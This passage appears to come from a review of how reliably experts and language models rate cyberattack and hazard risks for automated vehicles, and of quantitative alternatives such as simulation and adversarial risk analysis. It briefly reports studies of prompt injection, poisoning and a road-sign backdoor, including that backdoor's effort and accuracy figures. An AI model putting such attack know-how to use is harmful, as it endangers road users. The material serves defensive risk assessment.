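The last column follows from the split. Participants did barely better than a coin toss on scope, and one wrote that asking ten people gives "10 coin tosses".

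Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient instead of kappa. It compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if every level were equally likely. The coefficient was below 0.1 for scope in all five cases and 0.33 for the attack vector of the Chrome flaw. For the attack vector of an attack on a communication link, about 60% of assessors chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent". This split was similar to the one on Chrome, but the coefficient was 0.75 because "adjacent" is one level from "network" and "local" is two. This measure therefore also depends on assumed distances between levels.

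The disagreement over attack vectors matters for vehicles because ISO/SAE 21434's attack-vector approach uses the same four levels. If assessors of car software split the way these participants split over Chrome, 70% of them would rate the same flaw high and the rest would rate it low. People don't agree on the one judgement the approach requires, so it is less reliable than its simplicity suggests.

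The researchers chose these metrics because they were troublesome, so the figures don't describe CVSS as a whole. They also don't cover version 4.0, which drops scope and splits user interaction into passive and active. Version 4.0 keeps the four attack vectors, so disagreement over them may well persist.

### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rated two of the same weaknesses again, along with two new ones. For 68% of them, the severity band changed for at least one of the two weaknesses they rated again.

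Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so people had not simply become stricter. If each rating had an independent 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two ratings. The figures therefore fit general inconsistency across participants better than carelessness by a few. Some changes may be small, since a score that moves from 6.9 to 7.0 changes the rating from medium to high.

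Vehicle teams are supposed to reassess attacks as tools and knowledge improve. If their ratings are this unsteady, a higher rating after nine months doesn't show that the attack has become easier. To find out, a team would need to compare the individual factors behind the old and new ratings, or have someone rate the old evidence again as a control.

### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

At least one study has directly tested whether assessors agree when they use HARA. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments to rate a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel. They worked in three groups of four, and each group had to agree on ratings for two events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod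 braking for no reason.

The groups worked in four rounds of 25 minutes each. The researchers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, they handed out rules for choosing severity and controllability ratings from quantities such as speed and time to collision.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | ASIL A, B and C | QM, A and B |
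| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

The second-round ratings for the collision are the most worrying. Two groups wanted the second-strictest development requirements, and the third thought ordinary quality management was enough.

Khastgir and colleagues see signs of improvement in the last two rounds, but the evidence is weak. No group went through all four rounds without the rules, so the agreement in round 4 could be due to practice or people carrying arguments from one group to another. The groups also had different reasons for their unanimous A. Two rated severity S1 and the other S2. Since the ASIL table works like a sum, they must also have differed on operational exposure or controllability, which offset the difference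 in severity.

The researchers wrote no rules for rating operational exposure, because they and other experts had expected everyone to choose E4. But the assessors' ratings for the collision varied more on operational exposure than on severity or controllability. One possible reason is that exposure can be rated by frequency or by share of driving time, an ambiguity that Krisper criticises.

A much larger set of HARA ratings seems to show better agreement. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces unintended drive force. Two safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time. But they had trained together on how to apply the levels, and they were reviewing ratings already settled in workshops. It is easier to accept an existing rating than to arrive at the same one alone. The 90% figure also includes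 agreement on written descriptions, and it is not corrected for chance.

### Attack feasibility without a direct test

There seems to be no published experiment in which separate teams rate the same attack paths under ISO/SAE 21434. The closest evidence is from Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), who work for a company that supplies carmakers. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* describes their experience. According to Breier and Hou's summary, the attack-potential method gave the supplier's analysts inconsistent results that often didn't reflect reality, and analysts interpreted "window of opportunity" very differently.

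That factor alone can change a rating. The black-box patch scored earlier drops from high to medium if an assessor calls the window moderate instead of easy, and to low if another calls it difficult.

More factors also give assessors more chances to disagree. If two assessors choose the same level for each factor 80% of the time, and agreement on one factor is independent of agreement on the others, they match on all five in about a third of cases. Their final ratings will match more often, because each rating covers a range of sums. A team that compared only final ratings would therefore miss many differences.

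In the CVSS results, professionals split almost evenly over a factor with two levels and a written definition, so it would be surprising if TARA assessors always agreed on what counts as "moderate" or "difficult". But the CVSS results can't be used to estimate a kappa for TARA.

For attacks on machine learning, the evidence is thinner still. Neither FRAME's expert check nor the assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues compared independent ratings.

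### Fifty-six attacks with similar scores

High agreement means little if a scale gives nearly everything the same rating. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether existing scales can distinguish between attacks on language models, a subject outside safety-critical engineering. They used 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, model copying and poisoning.

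The researchers had three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) score every attack with four schemes: CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. The OWASP Risk Rating is an older method from the publisher of AIVSS, and SSVC uses a decision tree to sort weaknesses. The researchers averaged the three ratings for each factor, rounded the result, and reviewed the models' reasoning.

The scores varied little between attacks. Factors with broad definitions separated the attacks better than factors with a fixed set of technical values, such as those in CVSS. That makes sense for an attack that makes a chatbot break its rules, because it can succeed without stealing data or shutting anything down, the effects that CVSS's impact metrics measure.

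Some of the uniformity may come from averaging the models' ratings, which pulls scores towards the middle and hides how far the models' ratings differed. For example, ratings of 2, 5 and 8 average to 5, and so do ratings of 4, 5 and 6.

Two assessors using such a scale can agree on almost every attack without helping defenders decide where to start. Suppose each rates 55 of the 56 attacks high and one low, but they pick different exceptions. They agree on 54 attacks, or 96%, yet kappa is about −0.02. If both rate all 56 attacks high, kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

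Vehicle assessments can have the same problem. In the DREAD assessment by Wong Paz and colleagues, 34 of 42 threats received the highest damage rating used. Two assessors who assigned that rating just as often, but at random, would agree on about two-thirds of the threats. A team that tests a scale for agreement should include attacks it expects to be easy and others it expects to be nearly impossible, and check that the two groups receive different ratings.

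### Language models as raters

A language model can quickly rate thousands of cases using the same instructions. Yang and colleagues already use language models to draft TARA ratings. But a model that always makes the same mistake is reliable without being valid, and the mistake affects every rating in the file.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their raters on nine known software weaknesses. Every CVSS metric matched the existing rating for seven of the nine, but all four SSVC values matched for only one, so their finding that the results closely aligned with existing ratings holds for CVSS but not for SSVC. They attribute two of the mismatches to a drop in real attacks since the original rating. The gap between CVSS and SSVC may also exist because CVSS ratings of old weaknesses are widely available online and the models may have remembered them. They could not rely on memory to rate an adversarial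 patch against an unreleased car, which has no published rating.

In a harder test, Wu and colleagues gave nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a driving situation and three similar solved cases. They scored the answers against the experts' ratings using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every level equally, so a model can't do well just by choosing the most common level. The best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for operational exposure, 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the resulting ASIL.

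In one case, a vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down from 40 km/h. The experts rated controllability C1, which led to ASIL B. A model rated it C3, which led to ASIL D, apparently because its rating reflected how severe a collision would be and not the room to avoid one. Crude hand-written rules did better on controllability than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

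Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made their ratings worse. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B or C hazards that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. These errors are the most dangerous because a QM rating removes the special safety requirements.

The scores measure agreement with one set of experts, and the pod workshop suggests that another set might have chosen differently, but some gaps are too large for the choice of experts alone to explain. Models were more useful for judging text. When one graded hazard descriptions and safety goals against an expert's version, its grades had correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 with those of certified engineers. A team could reasonably use a model to look for overlooked situations and have people assign the levels.

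### Remedies

Worked examples beside each level are the most obvious remedy, but published examples did not bring agreement in the CVSS survey. Its Chrome and Acrobat flaws came from the official collection of examples, which gives the correct ratings, yet participants split 70 to 30 and 60 to 40. About 30% had never read the official documents, and only a quarter normally used them when rating.

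Participants who did use them scored about 0.4 standard deviations better, while years of experience with CVSS made no difference. The better scores may only reflect that careful people are more likely to look things up, and all the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation. Still, it seems sensible to put examples on the rating form itself. For attack potential, an example could show whether a graduate student who regularly computes adversarial patches counts as "proficient" or "expert".

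**Decision rules** replace a general judgement with narrower questions, such as how fast the vehicle is going. The pod workshop tested them directly, with mixed results. All three groups rated the collision S3 in round 2, but two changed to S2 after they received the rules. The variation in controllability ratings also increased for both events. These disagreements arose partly because the researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop and left out the type of collision, so the groups made their own assumptions about it.

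Rules can also lead assessors to agree on a poor rating. With strong braking, less than 6 metres to the obstacle and less than a second to a collision, the workshop's table gives C2 below 11 km/h but C1 between 11 and 16 km/h, which rates the faster pod as easier to control. Khastgir and colleagues told participants not to question the rules and left their validity for later work. Anyone who writes such a table for attacks should check that a harder attack never gets a higher feasibility rating than an easier one.

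According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), assessors' ratings vary even when they use tabulated data. The paper therefore recommends classifying pessimistically. This protects against ratings that are too low, but assessors can still disagree about how pessimistic to be.

Agreement can be measured only if assessors rate independently before they discuss. The pod workshop recorded only what each group settled on, so nobody knows how many individuals gave way to a confident colleague. CVSS users reported that about ten people usually take part in a rating. This may make the results steadier than a survey of individuals suggests, but the ten aren't independent if they all hear the same opening opinion. Khastgir and colleagues considered having a second team repeat each analysis but rejected the idea as too slow and expensive for carmakers.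 Double-rating a sample of attacks would cost much less and still show which factors cause the most disagreement.

Recorded reasons help explain why assessors disagree, though they don't make them agree. Khastgir and colleagues learned from the groups' explanations that the missing collision type had caused trouble. Reasons can also reveal that someone decided on a score first and then chose the inputs to produce it. When the formula scored a minor weakness too high, one CVSS user chose "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score, and admitted it in a comment. A reviewer who saw only the score would have had no reason to question it.

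## What quantitative risk analysis adds and what it needs

Two assessors who both write "medium" may have very different amounts of harm in mind. In a quantitative analysis, they would have to estimate how many attacks to expect, what share will succeed and how much harm each successful attack will cause. Because they can't know these numbers exactly, they express each as a probability distribution, which is a range of possible values with the likelihood of each. Multiplying the distributions gives the expected harm and shows how uncertain that estimate is.

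### An invented fleet

Suppose analysts for a fleet of driverless cars want to know how many injuries to expect from people tampering with stop signs. They think there will be 1 to 100 attempts a year, that 1% to 20% of attempts will make a car run the sign, and that 0.1% to 10% of those successes will injure someone. The middle column below is the geometric midpoint of each range.

| | Low | Middle | High |
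|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 4.5% | 20% |
| Share of successes that injure someone | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Injuries per year (product) | 0.00001 | 0.0045 | 2 |

The estimates range from one injury in 100,000 years to two injuries every year. An assessor thinking of the middle column might call this a medium risk, and a reader would not know that the estimate could be several hundred times too high or too low.

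Either extreme would require all three quantities to be at the same end of their ranges, which is unlikely. To estimate how unlikely, the analysts can run a simulation that draws one value from each range, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. If they consider 1 to 10 attempts as likely as 10 to 100, and treat the other ranges the same way, 90% of the results fall between about 0.00014 and 0.14 injuries a year. The average is 0.029, or one injury every 34 years. That is more than six times the middle estimate, because a few bad combinations account for most of the expected harm.

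The simulation also shows which estimates to improve first. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attempts and the share that cause injury each contribute about 41% of the variance in the result, while the success rate contributes only 17%. Most research on attacks measures success rates, but even a perfect measurement of the success rate would leave most of the uncertainty for this fleet.

These results assume that the three quantities are independent, which is probably wrong because an attack that works well will attract imitators. If attempts and success rates rose and fell together perfectly, the extremes would stay the same but the average would roughly double, to 0.057 injuries a year.

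### What experiments and past records can supply

The success rate in an attack experiment doesn't measure how often anyone attempts the attack. The false signs that fooled two commercial cars 97% of the time might be used every week or never. Multiplying 97% by the cost of a crash gives the expected loss per attempt, not per year of driving, and only if every success leads to a crash. Likewise, if the fleet's 1% to 20% came from tests of whether a model misread a sign, the injury share would have to account for the cars that stopped despite the misreading.

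The number of attempts is hard to estimate from past records, because a clean record is weak evidence when harm is rare. Even at 0.14 injuries a year, near the top of the simulated range, the fleet would have about an even chance of going five years without one. Failed attempts would be more informative because there are more of them, but a sticker that has no effect on the car may leave nothing in its logs.

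A longer record would help if the attack rate stayed the same, but attackers adapt, and a newly published pattern or a software update can change the rate within days. Insurers face a milder version of this problem with car theft. New tools change the theft rate too, but insurers have plenty of thefts to count.

### A defence graph for fake GPS signals

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs* (Behfarnia and Eslami, 2019) is an early attempt to quantify the risk of attacks on vehicles. It uses a Bayesian network to model GPS spoofing, in which an attacker sends fake satellite signals so that the car miscalculates its position. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events, with a table giving the probability of each event under every combination of the events that feed into it. GPS spoofing is not an attack on a learned model, but Behfarnia and Eslami suggest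 that the same method could be applied to cameras and LiDAR.

The graph contains six defensive techniques, each made up of smaller checks. The timing technique, for example, checks when signals arrive and whether the receiver's clock stays consistent. One version of this technique's table works out as follows.

| Arrival check | Clock check | Chance of this combination | Chance the fake signal gets past |
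|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Detects | 0.57 × 0.34 = 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Detects | Misses | 0.57 × 0.66 = 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Misses | Detects | 0.43 × 0.34 = 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Misses | Misses | 0.43 × 0.66 = 0.28 | 0.995 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives about a 32% chance that the fake signal gets past the timing technique. The full network repeats this kind of calculation for all 16 events.

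The likelihood of a successful attack is 5.3% when signal authentication is the only defence. Adding the timing technique lowers it to 2.5%, and using all six techniques lowers it to below 0.01%. A manufacturer could use such results to decide whether a fifth or sixth technique is worth its cost, which a four-level matrix can't show.

Behfarnia and Eslami derive their starting probabilities from ordinal scores, which don't measure how often something happens. Following EVITA, they use scores from 0 to 3 for the expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. The scores add up to 7 out of a possible 12, so they set the probability that the arrival check detects a fake signal at 7/12, or 0.58. But a check that scores 7 out of 12 for difficulty might catch 5% of fake signals or 99%. In the alternative version, they divide a CVSS score by ten. The two versions give similar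 results, but that is weak support because both start from ordinal scores.

When the analysis allows for errors of 10% in the defences, the likelihood of successful spoofing with all six techniques in place rises about 17-fold, from 0.008% to 0.13%. With the same errors, adding the timing technique to authentication raises the likelihood from 5.8% to 8.2%. An extra check that the car could ignore shouldn't make spoofing easier, so either the errors include harmful interference between techniques or the model has a flaw.

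Very small likelihoods also depend on the defences failing for different reasons. A spoofer good enough to imitate the timing of real signals can probably match their power too. The likelihood assumes that someone attempts an attack, so the fleet's analysts could use it as a success rate but would still need to estimate the number of attempts.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis estimates attack attempts without assuming that the future will resemble the past. The analyst works out what an attacker would gain from each option and assumes that the attacker picks the best one.

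Suppose a criminal would make €100,000 from a successful attack on the fleet and lose €4,000 on a failed one. With a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is

0.05 × €100,000 − 0.95 × €4,000 = €1,200,

so attacking beats doing nothing. If a new defence halves the chance of success, the expected gain becomes a loss of €1,400, and the criminal gives up or turns to another company. An analyst who kept the number of attempts fixed would credit the defence with halving the harm, when it has in fact driven this attacker away.

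The company doesn't know what the attacker would gain or lose. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the attacker's values and beliefs as random. A computer draws a set of them, finds the attacker's best option, and repeats this many times. If attacking the fleet is the best option in 300 of 1,000 draws, the estimated probability that the attacker will choose it is 30%.

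A second simulation follows each attack through the system. The analyst divides the system into blocks, such as perception and navigation, and gives each a probability of failing to stop the attack. For a block that relies on machine learning, Camacho and colleagues suggest reading this probability from a curve of the model's accuracy against attacks of increasing strength. In their example, under one attack, a classifier of handwritten digits is about 87% accurate without a defence and 93% accurate with one, so the failure probabilities are 0.13 and 0.07. These figures also include any mistakes the classifier would make without an attack. A carmaker would need a curve for its own model, and the curve would differ between attacks.

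The test case for the whole method was a simplified version of a real one, a company that rents out automated vehicles. A terrorist group and a criminal gang could attack the company or one of two competitors by fooling the vehicles' machine-learning models, and the terrorists could also jam GPS and other signals. The company faced two untargeted threats as well, denial of service and faulty or malicious updates. Within a budget of €3,400, it could buy a module that makes its models more robust, a firewall, a package for patching and intrusion detection, and one of two insurance policies.

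With only the basic insurance, the simulated loss exceeded €1.32 million in the worst 5% of years. The best affordable combination, which added the robustness module and the patching package, cost €2,300 and cut that figure to about €60,000.

| Combination, each with insurance and the robustness module | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance, patching and intrusion detection | €2,300 | €22,835 |
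| Fuller insurance, firewall | €2,950 | €43,919 |
| Basic insurance, firewall | €1,800 | €48,186 |

The table shows that the cheapest of the three combinations saves €500 but adds about €25,000 to the expected loss. A list of threats rated high or medium could not show the company this trade-off. The best choice stayed the same when Camacho and colleagues varied how strongly the company dislikes large losses.

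The rental example measures only financial loss, equipment damage and hours out of service. It omits deaths and injuries, which the wider framework can include, so its euro figures can't replace a severity rating under ISO 26262. Someone would have to estimate injuries separately and decide how to weigh them against money.

The attacker model also depends on guesses about who attacks and why. It assumes that attackers know the company's defences and choose whatever serves them best. This assumption fits an extortion gang better than a teenager who sticks a pattern on a stop sign out of curiosity. The model also doesn't account for competitors improving their own defences. Camacho and colleagues admit that the method is technical and requires intensive modelling, but argue that the values at stake justify the effort. They expect later analyses to be easier because companies with similar systems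 could reuse the same blocks and distributions.

### Measuring damage and effort

A company can also measure an attack by carrying it out on its own model. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, did this with a backdoor in a network that reads German road signs. They tampered with half of the training images and recorded the attack's effects and what it required.

The network's accuracy fell from 94% on the original data to 6% on the poisoned data. The attack took 21 steps, such as choosing a trigger and training a substitute model, and ran for 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes). It used 9% of the processor and about 8 GB of memory on a common gaming graphics card.

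Schröder and Breier keep these measurements of effort separate, which is more honest than combining them with invented weights. Hardware and computing time could be converted into money, but the number of steps has no natural unit because it depends on how finely someone divides the work.

They combine the damage into one score by subtracting each of four performance measures from 1 and adding the results. They report a score of 4.62, but four numbers between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4. Their values for the poisoned data give 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89. All four measures also roughly reflect how often the network is wrong, so the sum adds little to the accuracy figure.

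The 17 minutes are useful as a lower limit, since they exclude the time an attacker would need to get tampered images into a carmaker's training data. That step is likely to be the hard part, and few attackers could hope to alter half of the data. Schröder and Breier class the result as a critical risk, but they did not measure how often anyone would try this or how a car would react to the misread signs.

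The amount of computation an attack requires limits how many attacks an attacker can try. In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) found through large-scale experiments that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. This gives them a computational advantage over defenders. It is also a reason not to assume that computation will keep the number of attempts against the fleet low, although printing and placing the patterns still takes effort.

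Meyers also found that common measures of robustness are poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks. An analyst who turns a robustness score into a success rate may therefore get a precise but wrong number. The thesis instead develops a measure that predicts when a model will fail under attack, so that developers can reject weak designs early. It also extends this measure to costs and finds that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without lowering accuracy. These results are more useful for choosing between designs than for estimating the fleet's yearly harm.

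### Asking experts for probabilities

Where measurements are missing, experts can give probabilities instead of grades. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to do this for 24 kinds of AI risk, a range that extends well beyond safety-critical engineering. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

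Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Each level had descriptions for ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
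| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

This method falls between a rating and a full model. The levels are still words, but they have limits that anyone can look up, and an expert who is unsure can show it by spreading points across them. Someone who expects little harm but sees a small chance of disaster might put 80 points on "negligible" and 5 on "catastrophic", which a single grade could not express.

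One of the 24 risks was attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security, a subject in which 103 of the experts claimed expertise. It ranked outside the top five for average severity, so it scored at most 3.44 out of 5, the average for the fifth-ranked risk. The panel estimated a 5% to 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The category covers everything from leaked data to manipulated outputs in every industry, so this estimate can't be used to rate the risk to one carmaker's system for reading road signs.

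Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. In the separate category of AI used for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without new precautions was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual answers. If all 84 experts who claimed expertise in that category answered, the interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 29 percentage points. With an average of 21%, that means many answers were close to zero and some were very high.

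The full distribution of each expert's severity ratings is more useful than the average score, which discards part of what the expert supplied. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" and one who splits them equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic" both produce an average score of 3, although the first expects at most 99 casualties and the second sees an even chance of more than a million deaths.

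The probabilities themselves are also open to doubt. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief rather than of real-world frequencies, and they cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did.

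A vehicle team could use the same method but write its own levels, since the ones above put a single death and a 50-car pile-up in the same row. It might ask what share of successful attacks on a stop sign would cause no injury, a light injury, a severe injury, one death or several deaths. By collecting the first answers anonymously, the team would also record the individual disagreements that the workshop on the driverless pod missed.

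### Deciding with numbers or with ratings

The fleet's analysts can use test results to calculate how much to change a numerical estimate, which they couldn't do with a rating of "medium". Suppose they design 50 different patches for the company's own network, and none makes a car run the sign. The chance of all 50 failing would be about 1 in 70,000 if the true success rate were 20%, but 60% if it were 1%. Updating the original range with this evidence by Bayes' rule lowers the average success rate from 6.3% to 2.1%, and expected injuries from 0.029 to about 0.010 a year.

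The patches have to differ because, in the car tests by Wang and colleagues, each patch either worked every time on a given car or failed every time. Fifty runs with one patch would therefore be closer to one test than to 50. The update also covers only the kinds of patches the testers thought of.

Numbers make it possible to compare remedies even when the most uncertain number, how many attacks will be attempted, is missing. If one fix halves the share of attacks that succeed and another cuts the share of successful attacks that injure someone by 80%, the second prevents more injuries however many attempts there are. Using both leaves 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the original injuries, provided that neither fix interferes with the other and attackers don't respond. Ordinal levels don't allow this arithmetic, as Cox and Krisper both complain.

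The main reasons to use ratings are practical. A team can assign them quickly, before a prototype exists, and most threats will never need a quantitative model. Made-up probabilities can also do more harm than a rating of "medium", because readers tend to assume that a figure like 0.58 was measured. An analysis that starts from ratings rescaled into probabilities has the drawbacks of a quantitative method and few of its benefits.

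Whether the fleet needs more than a rating depends on what its owner has to decide. If the owner is willing to spend €1 million to prevent one injury, the expected harm is worth €29,000 a year, but the true figure could be as low as €10 or as high as €2 million.

| Possible fix, assumed to stop every attack | Is it worth buying? | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A setting in the next update, at no extra cost | Yes, anywhere in the range | That the attack can injure someone |
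| Extra sensors for €5 million a year | No, not for this threat alone | The upper end of the range |
| A monitoring service for €20,000 a year | Depends on the estimate | The whole distribution |

A rating is enough for the free setting, and a simulation would only delay the update. A rating is also enough if a regulation or the company's own policy requires a fix for any attack that could injure someone. Ruling out the extra sensors takes more than a rating, but only one multiplication. They might still be worth buying if they also prevent ordinary accidents.

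The decision about the monitoring service justifies the work. The service costs €20,000 a year, less than the expected harm of €29,000, so a company that goes by averages would buy it. But it would pay for itself in only about a quarter of the simulated scenarios, and a company that goes by the middle estimate, €4,500, would turn it down. If all 50 patches failed, the expected harm would drop to about €10,000, and the service would no longer be worth its price. If ten of them worked, the case for buying it would be much stronger. Either result would change or settle the decision, so the company should be willing to pay a fair amount for the tests.
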